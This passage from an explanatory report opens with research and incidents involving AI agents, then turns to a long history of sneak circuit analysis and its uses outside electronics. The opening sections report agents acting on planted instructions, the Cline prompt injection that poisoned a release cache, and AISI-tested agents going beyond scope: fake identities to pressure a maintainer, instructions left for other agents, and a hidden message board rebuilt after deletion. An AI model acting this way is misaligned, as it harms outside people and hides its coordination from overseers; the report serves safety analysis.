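Li and colleagues left out tasks that the agents couldn't complete even when a user directly asked for the harmful action. This is reasonable when testing willingness, but it raises the success rates. Developers have since released stronger models than the seven tested. The tools in this test were simulated, but about 40% of the attacks also succeeded for each of two models when the researchers repeated it in OpenCode, a real framework for coding agents. Those agents used working files, databases and web connections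 in isolated workspaces.

In these tests, the executor was always an agent. In the escapes Pillar Security found, the executor was usually a trusted program outside the sandbox that later acted on the coding agent's files (Cohen, Lisichkin and Fogel, *The Week of Sandbox Escapes*, 2026).

### A test that reached the real internet

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, came across delayed pathways that nobody had asked an agent to build. In July 2026 it was measuring how well seven models could solve hacking challenges on simulated networks. The agents had open internet access so they could download tools. According to AISI's *Incident Report* (2026), agents went outside the intended scope in 10 of the 122 runs, taking 19 unsanctioned actions directed at real people and organisations. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of them, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol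 took the other two in a single run.

Several of these actions would have caused harm later. In the most serious case, an agent proposed malicious code to a real open-source project and created fake online identities to pressure the project's maintainer into accepting it. The maintainer refused, but if the code had been accepted, it would have affected people who used the project afterwards. An agent also left instructions for other AI systems to find and carry out.

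One pathway did operate in full. An agent left public messages on GitHub offering to work with other agents on the same challenge, and explained how to reuse the accounts and materials it had set up. Agents in later runs found and used these. The stored change was the set of messages and accounts, the trigger was a later agent's search for help, and that later agent was the executor. The material stayed on GitHub after the first run ended, and AISI had to work with the site to remove what remained.

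AISI found no evidence that any of this caused real-world harm. The test does include an example, missing from NIST's request for information, of models taking such steps when no attacker had instructed them. The models were still working on their assigned task, though by means the testers had not approved, so the test isn't evidence that they had aims of their own.

How far the result applies elsewhere is debatable. AISI had turned off the developers' filters against hacking, and a mistake in some prompts made the challenge seem impossible to solve within the rules. Melanie Mitchell, a professor at the Santa Fe Institute, says in Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again*, "You ask an AI system to hack, and it hacks." She thinks the human decisions behind the test matter more than any tendency of the models to misbehave. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the testing organisation Apollo Research,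 takes the result more seriously because agents from several developers have behaved similarly, even though the developers have strong commercial reasons to prevent it. AISI's findings give his view some support, because in some runs agents overstepped even though they had what they needed to solve the challenge as intended.

This happened in ten of 122 runs (about 8%), including nine of the 43 runs with Mythos 5 (21%). Neither figure is a good estimate of how often an agent would do this, even in another hacking test, because the runs were not independent of each other. AISI traced most of the actions to one sustained line of activity by one agent, and later agents built on what it had left.

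Scientific American also reports a longer-lasting example from OpenAI. Agents that had taken part in a breach of Hugging Face, a website for sharing AI models, used an internal store of software packages as a message board, where they exchanged credentials and assignments over several weeks. OpenAI rebuilt the system, cancelled the credentials and deleted the board, but the agents recreated the board by another method. It isn't clear how much of the breach depended on the messages.

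### Incidents in ordinary use

As of early December 2026, there seems to be no well-documented public case in which an agent's ordinary change, with no attacker involved, later did damage through a pipeline or scheduled job, though a few incidents come close. A good account would have to establish what the agent changed and when, what later triggered the damage, which program acted and what damage resulted, as the accounts of the Knight, Google and Cloudflare failures do.

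The incident closest in form to a delayed pathway was an attack on Cline, which makes a coding agent of the same name. In December 2025 Cline began using an AI agent to sort problem reports filed on its GitHub page. Willison (2026) explains that this agent's workflow shared a cache, a store of reusable files, with the job that released new versions of Cline's software each night. Someone who planted an instruction in a problem report could get the agent to leave altered files in the cache, and the release job would load them that night. Unlike the sorting agent, the release job had the credentials to publish Cline's software.

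The Hacker News (2026) reports that an unknown attacker exploited this weakness. On 17 February 2026 somebody published an unauthorised version of Cline's command-line program. According to the company's account, reproduced in skybrian (2026), the only change was a step that also installed OpenClaw, a legitimate program, and the version was available for about eight hours. The harm was therefore small, though the same access would have allowed much worse. Some doubt remains about the route, as one headline in the AI Incident Database entry on the case describes the cache tampering only as "suspected".

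A timeline by the security company Snyk shows how hard such a pathway is to close. Cline's nightly jobs failed in odd ways between 31 January and 3 February. Cline fixed the weakness on 9 February, within 30 minutes of a researcher publishing it, and then replaced its credentials. But it did not properly cancel one of the old ones, and the unauthorised release came eight days after the fix.

The other candidate is an accident at Moonwell, a lending service that runs on a blockchain. In February 2026, the program that supplies Moonwell with market prices valued a token worth about $2,200 at just over a dollar. People and automated traders exploited the error, which left the service with $1.78 million in bad debt. Protos' *DeFi, meet Claude* traces the error to a code change that a human contributor submitted, with Claude Opus 4.6 as co-author. OECD's *AI-Generated Code Error Causes $1.78M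 Loss in DeFi Protocol Moonwell* (2026) classifies the accident as an AI incident.

The Moonwell loss is weak evidence about delayed pathways. The price was wrong in the code itself, so a reviewer might have caught it without tracing any other program. Claude's share of the blame is also uncertain. According to Web3 Is Going Just Great's *Moonwell lending protocol suffers $1.78 million loss*, the security auditor who first blamed Claude later accepted that even senior developers could have made the same mistake.

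Surveys suggest that AI-written code causes many failures, but they don't distinguish delayed harm from any other kind. *AI code causes real world production outages* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) reports that 81% of 300 senior engineering leaders had seen an outage or other incident linked to AI coding tools in the previous six months. Undo, which sells debugging tools, commissioned the survey and has a commercial interest in the result. In another survey, which paddo cites, 94% of 200 leaders rated AI-written code as better than human code at review, yet 78% reported more incidents traceable to it. Delayed pathways would produce that pattern, but so would ordinary bugs that reviewers miss. As paddo points out, the survey doesn't match any reviewed change with a later failure.

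### How common is this harm?

For planted material, Xu and colleagues' formula extends to the expected number of harmful outcomes among *N* agent tasks:

*N* × *P*(exposed) × *P*(stored, given exposed) × *P*(acted on, given stored)

Li and colleagues' experiments estimate the last two factors together. Their product, averaged over the three places where an agent could retain the material, was about a third for instructions and 56% for false facts. The experiments don't estimate how likely an agent is to encounter planted material, because the researchers supplied it every time. The results are equally compatible with a chance of one in a thousand tasks and one in a million, and the harm would be a thousand times greater at the higher rate.

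Even less is known about accidents. The risk depends on how likely an agent is to change something another program relies on, and how likely that program is to then do damage before anyone corrects the change. Neither probability can be estimated from the three large outages, because companies publish detailed accounts of spectacular failures but rarely of minor ones, such as a single missed backup. The outages do show that such failures happen at companies with skilled engineers and that one can cost hundreds of millions of dollars.

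Opportunities for delayed harm are growing. According to paddo, Guillermo Rauch of Vercel, a company that hosts websites, said in June 2026 that coding agents started more than half of its roughly six million daily deployments, up from under 3% six months earlier. A deployment puts a version of a site online, and many of these were only previews. If one in 100,000 agent-started deployments led to a delayed failure, a rate chosen only for illustration, there would be about 30 failures a day on Vercel alone, and most of them could be too minor for anyone to investigate.

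Small accidents of this kind are therefore probably already happening fairly often, while large ones are probably still rare. A loss on the scale of Knight's would be hard to hide, and somebody would have looked for the cause. The lack of documented small accidents is much weaker evidence that they are rare. Reporting to incident databases is mostly voluntary, and reports rarely record what an agent did, so an accident that began with an agent's change three weeks earlier may be listed as a failed backup or a crashed server, if it is reported at all.

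A company could estimate its own rate by recording, for each failure, which earlier changes it depended on and whether an agent had made any of them. Tracing those changes takes work. Even with its whole network failing, Cloudflare needed about two hours to become confident that the bot file was responsible, even though the change that caused the problem was less than half an hour old when the errors began.

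## How does sneak circuit analysis find faults when nothing is broken?

Knight, Google and Cloudflare each discovered a harmful combination of working parts only after it had done damage. Sneak circuit analysis looks for such combinations in a design beforehand. Boeing began developing it in early 1968 for NASA's Apollo programme, after officials in Houston realised that hidden wiring faults could destroy equipment or endanger astronauts.

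Rankin and White's *Sneak Circuit Analysis Handbook* (1970), written at Boeing, defines a sneak circuit as a path with a hidden electrical condition that causes an unwanted function or blocks a wanted one. No component has to fail. The designers build the condition in by accident, and it has no effect until the switches are in a particular combination.

### A launch command that stopped the engine

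The handbook's first example is a rocket on its launch pad. Two relays control the engine. Each is a switch that operates when current flows through its coil, an electromagnet. Current through one coil starts the engine, and current through the other stops it. Two connectors, a tail plug and a "fly-away umbilical", join the rocket to ground equipment, and both pull out as the rocket rises.

Current for the start command flows through the engine-on coil to a junction, A, and then through the tail plug to ground, the zero-volt side of the circuit. The engine-off coil connects A to a second junction, B. A wire runs from B through the fly-away connector to an abort switch. In the abort position, the switch connects B to power, so current flows from B through the engine-off coil to A and stops the engine. In the normal position, it connects B to ground so that stray voltages on the line can't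 cause an accidental abort.

Suppose the tail plug comes out first. Current from the engine-on coil still arrives at A but can't reach ground through the plug. The only remaining route runs backwards through the engine-off coil to B, then through the fly-away connector to the safety ground. An ordinary relay coil works whichever way the current flows, so the engine stops just after lift-off.

The reversal appears in the equations as a change of sign. Let *V* be the supply voltage, *R*₁ and *R*₂ the resistances of the engine-on and engine-off coils, and *i* the current through the engine-off coil, positive from B to A.

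- Before lift-off, A and B are both at zero volts, so *i* = 0.
- In a deliberate abort, B is at *V* and A is at zero, so *i* = *V*/*R*₂.
- With only the tail plug out, the two coils form a chain from power to ground, so *i* = −*V*/(*R*₁ + *R*₂).

If the coils have equal resistance, the reverse current is half as strong as in a deliberate abort. That may or may not be enough to operate the relay, and the current must also last until the relay has moved. It flows only while the tail plug is out and the other connector is still in, so the circuit is safe before and after that interval.

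Something very similar happened at Cape Canaveral on 21 November 1960, when NASA first tried to launch a Mercury spacecraft on a Redstone rocket, with nobody on board. NASA's *MR-1*, an extract from a history of Project Mercury, describes how the engine lit on time, lifted the rocket four or five inches at most and shut down. The rocket settled back on its fins. The spacecraft had received the signal that normally marks the end of powered flight, so it released its escape tower, which flew up 4,000 feet, and then deployed its parachutes.

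Two days later, the NASA manager George Low reported the engineers' explanation. One of the two prongs on the rocket's tail plug came out about half an inch before the other. On this flight the gap lasted 21 milliseconds, long enough for a relay to close and send a cutoff signal. Earlier Redstone missiles had flown with the same fault without trouble. They were lighter and rose faster, so the gap had presumably been too short for the relay to close.

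Rankin and White never name this flight, and describe their circuit as belonging to "a typical missile or launch vehicle". The link to the Redstone comes from Rome Air Development Center's *Automated Sneak Circuit Analysis Technique* (1990), a US Air Force report that gives a simplified version of the circuit. The link is probably right, since the mechanism matches, but the handbook's drawing isn't an exact record. It shows two separate connectors, while NASA's history describes two prongs on one plug. The Air Force report also puts the shutdown "a few seconds after launch", but the real rocket was already back on its pad by then.

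NASA added a longer ground cable, which kept the rocket electrically grounded until all the other plugs had disconnected. It also changed the circuit so that a cutoff signal could reach the spacecraft only after 130 seconds of thrust. A repeat flight succeeded on 19 December, according to NASA. The success fits the explanation but is weak evidence by itself, because earlier Redstones had also flown successfully with the fault.

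### Why failure analysis and testing can miss a sneak circuit

Failure modes and effects analysis is a common way to look for weaknesses in a design. An engineer lists the ways each component could fail, such as a relay sticking or a wire breaking, and works out what each failure would do to the whole system. An engineer studying the Redstone this way would consider a prong that jammed in its socket, but not two prongs that both came out properly, 21 milliseconds apart.

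Sneak circuit analysis assumes that every component works. The analyst considers people operating controls wrongly but doesn't systematically consider broken parts, and so may miss a danger that arises only when a relay sticks. Naval Sea Systems Command's *Contracting and Management Guide for Sneak Circuit Analysis (SCA)*, a US Navy guide from 1980, therefore recommends using sneak analysis alongside failure analysis, which it says leaves out operator errors.

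The usual protections against failure, such as backup components and running parts well below their limits, also have little effect on sneak circuits, according to Rome Air Development Center. A second copy of the launch circuit would have contained the same path as the first.

Testing can reveal a sneak circuit, but only if the testers happen to create the right conditions. NASA's checks before the 1960 launch couldn't have detected the fault, because it appeared only when the rocket had no ground connection. Testers can rarely try every combination of switch settings, because a system with *n* two-position switches has 2ⁿ of them. With 20 switches there are more than a million, even ignoring the order in which the switches move.

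### From drawings to network trees

An analyst first has to establish how the system is actually wired. Engineers often have overview drawings that show a whole function from end to end, but Rankin and White warn that these contain errors because people compile them by hand, for reference only. Their team worked mainly from the detailed drawings of each unit and the computer tapes used to make the cables. Even a small mistake or a later wiring change can invalidate the analysis, so analysts need to hear about every revision.

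Even accurate drawings leave some things out. Naval Sea Systems Command gives the example of an amplifier that oscillates because of stray capacitance, an unintended electrical coupling between nearby parts. Drawings don't include this coupling, so an analyst working from them wouldn't normally find it.

A spacecraft has too much wiring to study at once. The Apollo team divided the wiring into the main power supplies, the circuits that carry their power to equipment, the secondary supplies, and the signal circuits for controls and displays. They then redrew each part as a network tree, with power at the top and ground at the bottom. A tree shows the power sources, junctions, switches, grounds, diodes (which let current through in only one direction), and loads such as motors, lamps and relay coils. It leaves out wire numbers, most part names and physical positions, so a circuit that covers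 many pages of drawings can fit on one small sheet.

Two drawing rules are especially useful for finding hidden paths. First, the analysts draw every switch as closed in all its positions at once, so the tree contains every path that any setting could create. Second, they draw any connector that separates during normal operation as a switch. If they drew the rocket's tail plug as a permanent wire, the tree would show A always connected to ground, and they could easily overlook the reversal.

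### Domes and the H pattern

The analysts next identify the pattern, or topograph, that the branches form around each junction. In a power dome, two or more branches from power meet at a junction and continue to ground as one, like the letter Y. In a ground dome, one branch from power divides into two or more that go to ground, like an upside-down Y.

A power dome can connect two supplies that should stay apart. In the handbook's example, certain switch settings create a low-resistance path between two batteries whose voltages differ by 14 volts, so a large current can flow from one into the other. A ground dome can connect two ground points at slightly different voltages, and some equipment may then receive less than its full supply.

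In a dome, each branch leads either to power or to ground, whatever the switch settings. The H pattern has two junctions, A and B, joined by a crossbar, and each junction has one leg up to power and another down to ground. Current flows through the crossbar from A to B when the switches connect A to power and B to ground, and it flows the other way when they connect B to power and A to ground. A designer who put a component in the crossbar with one direction in mind may not have noticed that current can also flow in the other.

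The launch circuit is shaped like an H, with the engine-off coil as its crossbar. A's upper leg contains the engine-on coil, and its lower leg contains the tail plug. The abort switch connects B to either power or ground.

*Sneak Circuit Analysis for the Common Man* (Miller, 1989) describes another H in an aircraft. The normal switch for the cargo door gets its power through the landing-gear circuit, so it can open the door only when the gear is down. An emergency switch supplies the door directly. If someone turns on the emergency switch in flight while the normal switch is also on, current flows back through the normal switch and lowers the landing gear. Miller's remedy is a diode in line with the normal switch to block the reverse current.

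NASA's *Sneak Circuit Analysis Guideline for Electro-Mechanical Systems* (1995) lists five patterns: a single line with no junction, the two domes, a combination of the two domes, and the H. The guideline attributes almost half of critical sneak circuits to the H pattern. It gives no figures to support that share, but the explanation is plausible: an H usually contains more power sources, loads and switches than the other patterns, so it has more ways to go wrong.

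### Clues and impossible settings

A clue is a standard question that an analyst asks about a pattern to check for a known way a design can go wrong. For a power dome, the analyst might ask whether any switch setting joins supplies of different voltages. For an H, the analyst asks whether the current in the crossbar can reverse and, if so, what the reversed current would operate. According to NASA, the list for the H pattern has more than 60 clues.

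Rankin and White describe seven types of clue, which their team found by noticing what known sneak circuits had in common. Later lists also drew on electrical theory. Because clues come largely from past cases, an analyst who relies on them is more likely to recognise a familiar mistake than a new one.

The analyst starts with paths that look suspicious from the shape of the tree, then checks every junction in each operating mode, such as normal, backup and emergency. Finally, the analyst checks links between trees. A relay's coil may be in one tree and the contacts it moves in another, with no wire joining them. The analyst records these links separately because current in one tree can change the paths available in the other.

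Many of the paths in a tree can't occur, because the tree shows every switch closed in every position. The analysts open the switches again to match settings that are physically possible. In one Apollo tree, a switch had "normal" and "emergency" positions that couldn't both be closed, so any path that needed both existed only in the drawing. The handbook warns analysts not to draw every combination of settings. Instead, they draw the operating modes and use the clues to decide where to look more closely.

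To rule out a setting, an analyst has to know how the switch moves. Some switches make the new contact before breaking the old one, so both positions are closed for an instant. Rome Air Development Center warns that such a switch can briefly connect a main supply to its backup and damage one of them. An analyst who assumed the two positions never overlapped would discard a real path.

Under NASA's guideline, the analyst checks any path that still looks possible against the latest drawings and the equipment as built. The analyst then writes a report with a drawing of the path, an explanation, its effect on the whole system and a recommended correction. Unnecessary components and errors in the documents go into separate reports.

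### Four kinds of sneak condition

Rankin and White sort the conditions that an analyst may find into four kinds:

- **Sneak path:** current flows along an unexpected route. Naval Sea Systems Command gives the example of a car with its ignition off, its radio switched on, its hazard lights on and the driver's foot on the brake. The radio comes on and off with the flashing brake lights.
- **Sneak timing:** current flows, or something blocks a function, at an unexpected time. In the handbook's example, two independent controls send opposite commands to a motor-driven switch, which then cycles back and forth continuously.
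- **Sneak indication:** a display is false or ambiguous. For example, one lamp monitors two valves and lights when either of them closes, so an operator can't tell from the lamp that both are closed.
- **Sneak label:** a label leads someone to operate the wrong control. In the handbook's example, any one of several circuit breakers can power a whole system, so the handbook recommends labelling them all "SYS A SERVICE". With a narrower label, a technician might open one breaker and assume that the equipment was dead while another breaker still supplied it.

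A fault can be of more than one kind. The handbook attributes the launch example to both an unintended path and the bad timing of the connectors. False indications and misleading labels usually cause harm through a person's response to them, as when a false abort light leads a controller to stop a sound launch.

### What the method found and what it cost

By July 1970 the Apollo team had found more than 60 sneak circuits. Changes to the crew's procedures could prevent most of them. This was much easier than rewiring a spacecraft, but it left the paths in place and relied on the astronauts to avoid them. NASA's *Lessons Learned* (1993) reports that an analysis of Skylab, NASA's first space station, found 44 sneak circuits, as well as unnecessary components and documentation errors.

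These totals are good evidence that the method finds real design faults, but they are a poor measure of the harm prevented, because neither source estimates how many of the faults would have caused trouble in flight. Naval Sea Systems Command adds that the method has found numerous problems in mature systems that other analyses and tests had overlooked. But it acknowledges in its guide that it is "virtually impossible" to determine whether an analysis has found nearly all the sneak conditions in a system.

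Rankin and White call the analysis "expensive, but worthwhile" and argue that a single sneak circuit can cost more than the whole analysis. Boeing was selling the service, but the argument is easy to accept for a crewed spacecraft. For less critical systems it depends on the price, which Naval Sea Systems Command estimated from past contracts with a simple sum:

*C* = Σ *n*ₖ*w*ₖ

Here *n*ₖ is the number of parts of type *k*, and *w*ₖ is the cost of analysing each one. In 1979 dollars, *w* was $29 for a resistor, $79 for a relay or switch and $468 for a large integrated circuit. Analysing the guide's sample system of 1,000 parts came to $103,800. Small systems cost more per part to analyse, since even those with fewer than about 300 parts typically cost between $10,000 and $50,000. None of the contracts behind these figures was competitive, so competition might have lowered the prices.

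Much of the work required skilled labour. According to Miller, an analysis typically produced hundreds of network trees, and a team of specially trained analysts had to apply the clues to them. Naval Sea Systems Command advises against analysing more than 100 to 200 parts by hand. NASA recommends the method only for areas with a high potential for hazard. A customer can save money by having analysts examine only the connections between units, but the analysts may then miss sneak circuits inside the units.

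The analysis is best done as soon as the detailed design is complete. Analysts who start earlier waste effort on drawings that will change, and corrections become expensive if the work starts much later. Rankin and White also recommend a team independent of the designers, because the designers may share the assumptions that produced the fault.

Contractors kept many of their clue lists and much of their software secret. Miller observes that the method had gained a reputation as a "black art" that only specialists could practise. Secrecy also made it harder for customers to judge the work, since a report with few findings could mean either a sound design or a poor clue list. Naval Sea Systems Command advises customers to insist on seeing worksheets, network trees or similar records, which show what the analysts examined.

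Miller published rules that designers could follow from the start. One is to keep switches off the ground side of a load. Another is to give the supply and ground paths matching layouts when a connector has to go on the ground side. The launch circuit in the handbook breaks the second rule, because the engine-on coil can lose its ground connection while it still has power. Following such rules costs far less than finding and correcting a sneak circuit later, but Miller doesn't offer them as a substitute for a full analysis.

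### Early automation

Boeing first automated the tedious work of tracing wires from one drawing to the next. Staff converted the drawings of each unit into lists of connections and entered them on punched cards. A program combined these with the lists of cables between units, matched the ends of the wires and assembled complete paths. It then printed lists of the junctions, switches and loads, from which people sketched the trees. The program also reported wires that led nowhere, which exposed many errors in the drawings. *Sneak circuit analysis of instrumentation and control systems* (Rankin and Williams, 1974) recommends the computer-assisted method for industrial control systems.

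Rome Air Development Center's 1990 program ran on a personal computer. For power-switching circuits, it traced every loop-free path between the power and return points that the user chose. It marked a branch as suspicious if two paths went through it in opposite directions, which meant the branch could carry current both ways. This tests directly for the kind of reversal that makes the H pattern dangerous, without searching for H patterns or domes and without a clue list.

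The Center ran the program on its simplified Redstone circuit, and the program listed the path between the launch-command and engine-cutoff relays among nine reverse-current paths. This was an easy test because the fault was already known, and the Center expected the program to find many sneak conditions but not necessarily all. The program could detect that current might flow backwards through a coil, but the user had to decide whether each path could occur in practice and whether it mattered, as it would if the current stopped the engine.

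## Has sneak analysis worked outside electrical circuits?

Engineers have applied sneak analysis to hydraulic systems, chemical plants, software and computer security, but it is unclear how well it works in these fields. Few people have measured how many faults it finds or whether another method would have found them anyway, and most of the favourable reports come from people who developed a version of it.

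### A procedure for any kind of flow

The European Cooperation for Space Standardization (ECSS), a joint effort by the European Space Agency, national space agencies and industry associations, wrote a general version of the method. Its *Sneak analysis* (ECSS-Q-40-04A, 1997) defines a sneak circuit as an unexpected path for "mass, energy, data or logical sequence". This covers fuel in a pipe or a command in a program as well as current in a wire.

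Boeing's analysts drew all the wiring as network trees and looked for suspicious patterns. Analysts using the ECSS procedure begin with the possible harm. They identify the targets, which are items whose unwanted activation or inhibition could cause an undesired event, and the sources, which are items that contain mass, energy or data. They also fill in a table showing the state of every input and output in each planned operating mode. Then they search for paths:

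1. Choose a target.
2. Choose an undesired relation between the target and one or more sources, for example that the target is on while the source is off.
3. Choose a source.
4. Choose an operating mode.
5. Trace every path between the source and the target that is compatible with the mode, the components along the way and the undesired relation.
6. Repeat for the remaining modes, then for the remaining sources, undesired relations and targets.

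In the launch circuit from Boeing's handbook, the target would be the engine-off relay, the undesired relation would be the relay operating when nobody has ordered an abort, and the source would be the power supply for the start command. An analyst who traces the paths with the rocket on the pad finds nothing wrong, but finds the reverse current when tracing them again with only the tail plug disconnected.

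But the analyst finds the path only if that brief state is on the list of modes. ECSS's sample table does include a transition, between a heater's waiting and heating modes. On the real Redstone, nobody had planned for the two prongs to separate at different times, so an analyst who considered only planned modes would have discarded a real path. The analyst could have caught the mistake by using one of ECSS's clues, which is to check whether temporary current paths can exist while a switch is changing state.

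The search can take a lot of work. With five targets, three undesired relations per target, four sources and six modes, it would require 360 rounds of tracing, and each round might turn up several paths. ECSS recommends using a computer program where one is available.

Some paths operate only when other components are in a particular combination of states. ECSS calls this combination a facilitation condition. In the aircraft cargo-door circuit described earlier, current can lower the landing gear only if both door switches are on. To find such conditions, the analyst traces backwards from each component on the path to whatever controls it. The analyst then asks the designers whether the suspected problem is real. ECSS also asks analysts to group their reports on the same equipment, because several sneak circuits together can cause a problem that none would cause alone.

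ECSS's *Sneak analysis* (2010) replaced the 1997 standard. It kept the same procedure, but as a technical memorandum, a type of document that ECSS considers unsuitable for direct use in tenders or contracts. The software procedure had been a binding part of the standard, but the memorandum includes it for information only. ECSS re-confirmed the memorandum in December 2022, and it still applies when ECSS's safety standard or an agreement with a customer requires sneak analysis. The lower status probably makes suppliers less likely to use the method, but it doesn't show that the method had failed.

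### Four questions that fit any system

Boeing's clues came largely from past mistakes. ECSS derives some of its questions from logic instead, starting with four general ones:

- Can an undesired flow switch the target on?
- Can an undesired flow switch the target off?
- Can an intended flow switch the target on at the wrong time?
- Can an intended flow switch the target off at the wrong time?

The two questions about timing are needed only when the target has to be on or off during a certain period.

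To make the questions specific, the analyst lists every combination of states and turns each wrong one into a question to investigate. Suppose a target *T* should be on when two sources, *S*₁ and *S*₂, are both on, and off otherwise. The three items have 2³ = 8 combinations of on and off, and four of these are wrong. *T* could be on with only *S*₁ on, with only *S*₂ on or with neither on, or it could be off with both on.

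With *N* sources and *M* targets there are 2^(*N*+*M*) combinations, so ten sources and five targets give 32,768. ECSS suggests leaving out sources unrelated to a particular target and concentrating on the most critical targets.

An analyst can ask these questions about a kind of system that nobody has studied before, so they are the easiest part of the method to apply elsewhere. Answering them still requires a good map of the system. ECSS also keeps a list of clues about particular components, drawn from experience. According to ECSS (2010), the current list covers electrical and electronic equipment, programs written in Ada, and hydraulic systems. Anyone analysing something else would have to write new clues.

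ECSS's bibliography includes trials on hydraulic systems and on computer-controlled satellite equipment, but the standard doesn't report how many faults they found.

### Chemical plants

Chemical engineers commonly look for dangers with a hazard and operability study, or HAZOP. A team goes through the plant's drawings section by section and asks what would happen if a flow, temperature or pressure departed from its intended value, for instance if a flow stopped or reversed.

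In *Sneak analysis applied to process systems*, Whetton (1992) argued that HAZOP and similar methods were poor at finding hazards caused by incorrect flow, including flows of information and actions. Whetton proposed representing the plant as an electrical circuit and analysing it with existing sneak analysis techniques. A pump might be treated as a battery, a valve as a switch and a one-way valve as a diode. The comparison isn't exact, since current needs a complete circuit but a liquid can run into an empty tank and stay there. Whetton added some rules and clues specific to chemical processes, and meant the method to supplement HAZOP.

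Another safety engineer, J. R. Taylor, traced paths directly from sources of harm, such as a poison, a corrosive chemical or something that might start a fire, to targets such as a person, a fuel or another chemical. In one of Taylor's examples, two chemicals can meet unexpectedly in a drain. This could happen even if every pipe and valve worked properly, and a team reviewing the plant one section at a time might never consider the two chemicals together.

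*Sneak Path Security Analysis (SPSA) for Industrial Cyber Security* (Baybutt, 2003) cites Whetton and Taylor for the claim that sneak analysis can find accident scenarios that HAZOP missed. Baybutt adds that sneak analysis can quickly identify accidents with several causes, and mentions an example of Taylor's that involved seven events and conditions.

The claim is believable because reviewers ask different questions in the two methods. But Baybutt gives no counts, and almost any second review of a plant will find something new. The Process Improvement Institute, a consultancy, had pairs of equally expert teams carry out separate HAZOPs of the same unit at several sites. About 80% of their findings overlapped, and each team missed 5% of the major accident scenarios that the other found. So if a HAZOP found 100 major scenarios and a sneak analysis then added five, a second HAZOP might have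 added about as many.

A fairer test would compare a HAZOP followed by a sneak analysis with a HAZOP followed by another HAZOP, giving both the same number of hours. Sneak analysis might well find more hazards than the second HAZOP, because two HAZOP teams ask the same kinds of questions and so may overlook the same kinds of accident, however expert they are. But the existing evidence shows only that sneak analysis can find additional hazards in a chemical plant, not that it finds more than a second HAZOP would.

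### Software

*Sneak Circuit Analysis*, a chapter of the Applied R&M Manual for Defence Systems, says engineers have "successfully extended" the method to software. It lists four kinds of software sneak: outputs, inhibits, timing and messages. These are roughly an unwanted result, a blocked function, an event at the wrong time and a misleading message. The chapter gives no examples or figures to support the claim of success.

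ECSS's software procedure works backwards. If a program controls a valve on a satellite, the analyst starts with the command that opens the valve and follows the code back to the inputs that could lead to it. At each branch, the analyst writes down the condition for taking it, such as *x* > 0. If the conditions contradict each other, or no planned operating mode allows them, the analyst abandons the path. The analyst ends up with a list of circumstances in which the software could open the valve when it shouldn't.

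ECSS expects the number of paths to be manageable if each of the program's modules has a cyclomatic complexity below about 10. In a simple module, this measure is the number of yes-or-no decisions plus one. Nine decisions in a row would give a complexity of 10 but up to 2⁹ = 512 paths, so a module close to the limit could still be tedious to analyse by hand.

ECSS advises against using sneak analysis on software with no connection to hardware if the project already requires inspections and static and dynamic analyses. In an inspection, people read the code. Static analysis examines the code without running it, and dynamic analysis observes the program as it runs.

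This advice is reasonable because hardware engineers needed sneak analysis to find faults that their other methods, which concentrated on broken parts, would miss. Code doesn't wear out, so nearly all software bugs occur without anything breaking, and programmers already have many ways to look for them. *A software reliability methodology using software sneak analysis, SW FMEA* agrees that software failures consist of logic errors and unintended paths, but treats this as a reason to use sneak analysis, together with a software version of failure analysis. Which view is right depends on how many bugs sneak analysis finds that the usual methods miss, and neither ECSS nor the defence manual gives a number.

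The software version had attracted enough attention for Jolliffe and Moffat (2003) to present *An Assessment of Software Sneak Analysis* at a British symposium on safety-critical systems. But at the same symposium in 2017, *Sneak Path Analysis* (Gregory, 2017) reported that safety engineers had not widely adopted sneak path analysis, the form of the method that focuses on unintended paths. Commercial secrecy about the clues probably contributed.

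ECSS's advice is less convincing when a path runs between programs that different people maintain. For example, people reviewing a backup program's code would have no reason to know that an agent might rename the folder the program copies.

### Security, where somebody is looking for the path

Baybutt adapted sneak analysis to protect the computers that control factories. In his version, the sources are adversaries, such as terrorists or disgruntled employees, and the targets are hardware, software and data that an adversary could use to cause harm. The barriers between sources and targets are countermeasures such as passwords, encryption and firewalls.

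The procedure has nine steps: collect information, draw the system's connections, identify the sources, identify the targets, trace the paths between them, record the possible events and their impacts, identify the existing barriers, estimate the risks, and recommend improvements. Baybutt's sample drawing connects a company's office network to a site network and then to the network that controls the machinery. For each path, the analyst roughly estimates the likelihood and severity of an attack, then multiplies the two to decide which paths to deal with first.

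This version drops the assumption that everything works as intended. Some of the paths are design flaws, as in the original method, but others exist only if the adversary defeats a barrier, for instance by obtaining a password. Including these paths is sensible for security, but it gives the analyst many more to consider, because almost any two connected computers have a path between them if enough barriers fail.

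Baybutt argues that the security version is simpler than conventional sneak analysis and doesn't need specialised software. It is simpler partly because it leaves out the clues about paths. The analyst has checklists for identifying sources, targets and barriers, but finds the paths by examining the routes through the drawing. This is probably the hardest step, and two analysts could easily get different results. Baybutt, whose employer Primatech sells software for recording such studies, illustrates the procedure with a sample drawing and worksheet but reports no test of how many weaknesses it finds.

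### Searching for paths with a computer

Loophole analysis, a related technique, finds the paths automatically. It checks software requirements before anyone writes the code. The requirements include use scenarios, which describe step by step how a person will use the system. The analyst combines all the scenarios into one graph, with a point for each step and an arrow to every step that can directly follow it.

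Let *M*ᵢⱼ be 1 if step *j* can come directly after step *i*, and 0 otherwise. A computer then works out the transitive closure, *M′*, in which *M′*ᵢⱼ is 1 if any chain of arrows leads from *i* to *j*. It starts with *M′* equal to *M*, takes each step *k* in turn, and applies this rule to every pair of steps:

*M′*ᵢⱼ ← *M′*ᵢⱼ or (*M′*ᵢₖ and *M′*ₖⱼ)

If *i* leads to *k* and *k* leads to *j*, then *i* leads to *j*. The analyst investigates the pairs in *M′* but not in *M*. A path counts as a loophole if it violates a stated policy.

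The developers' example is a train-ticket system. One scenario describes buying a ticket, and another describes adding money to an account. Both include paying by cash or card. Joining the scenarios creates a path on which a passenger sets out to add money to her account but pays for a ticket instead. Each scenario is reasonable by itself, but the system should keep the two operations separate, so its designers have to block the path.

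Comparing *M′* with *M* produces many false alarms. A scenario with *n* steps in a row has *n* − 1 arrows, and its closure has *n*(*n* − 1)/2 pairs. The comparison therefore flags (*n* − 1)(*n* − 2)/2 pairs, or 36 for ten steps, even if the scenario contains nothing unexpected. Separating real loopholes from ordinary sequences depends mostly on the policies, so a loophole that no policy forbids would probably go unnoticed. The search also can't find a path if one of its arrows is missing from the graph.

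The technique doesn't require the analyst to imagine an attacker's motives or skills, which helps when the cause might be an accident. But its developers supported it with only this small example, and in about 2016 they were just beginning to test their software.

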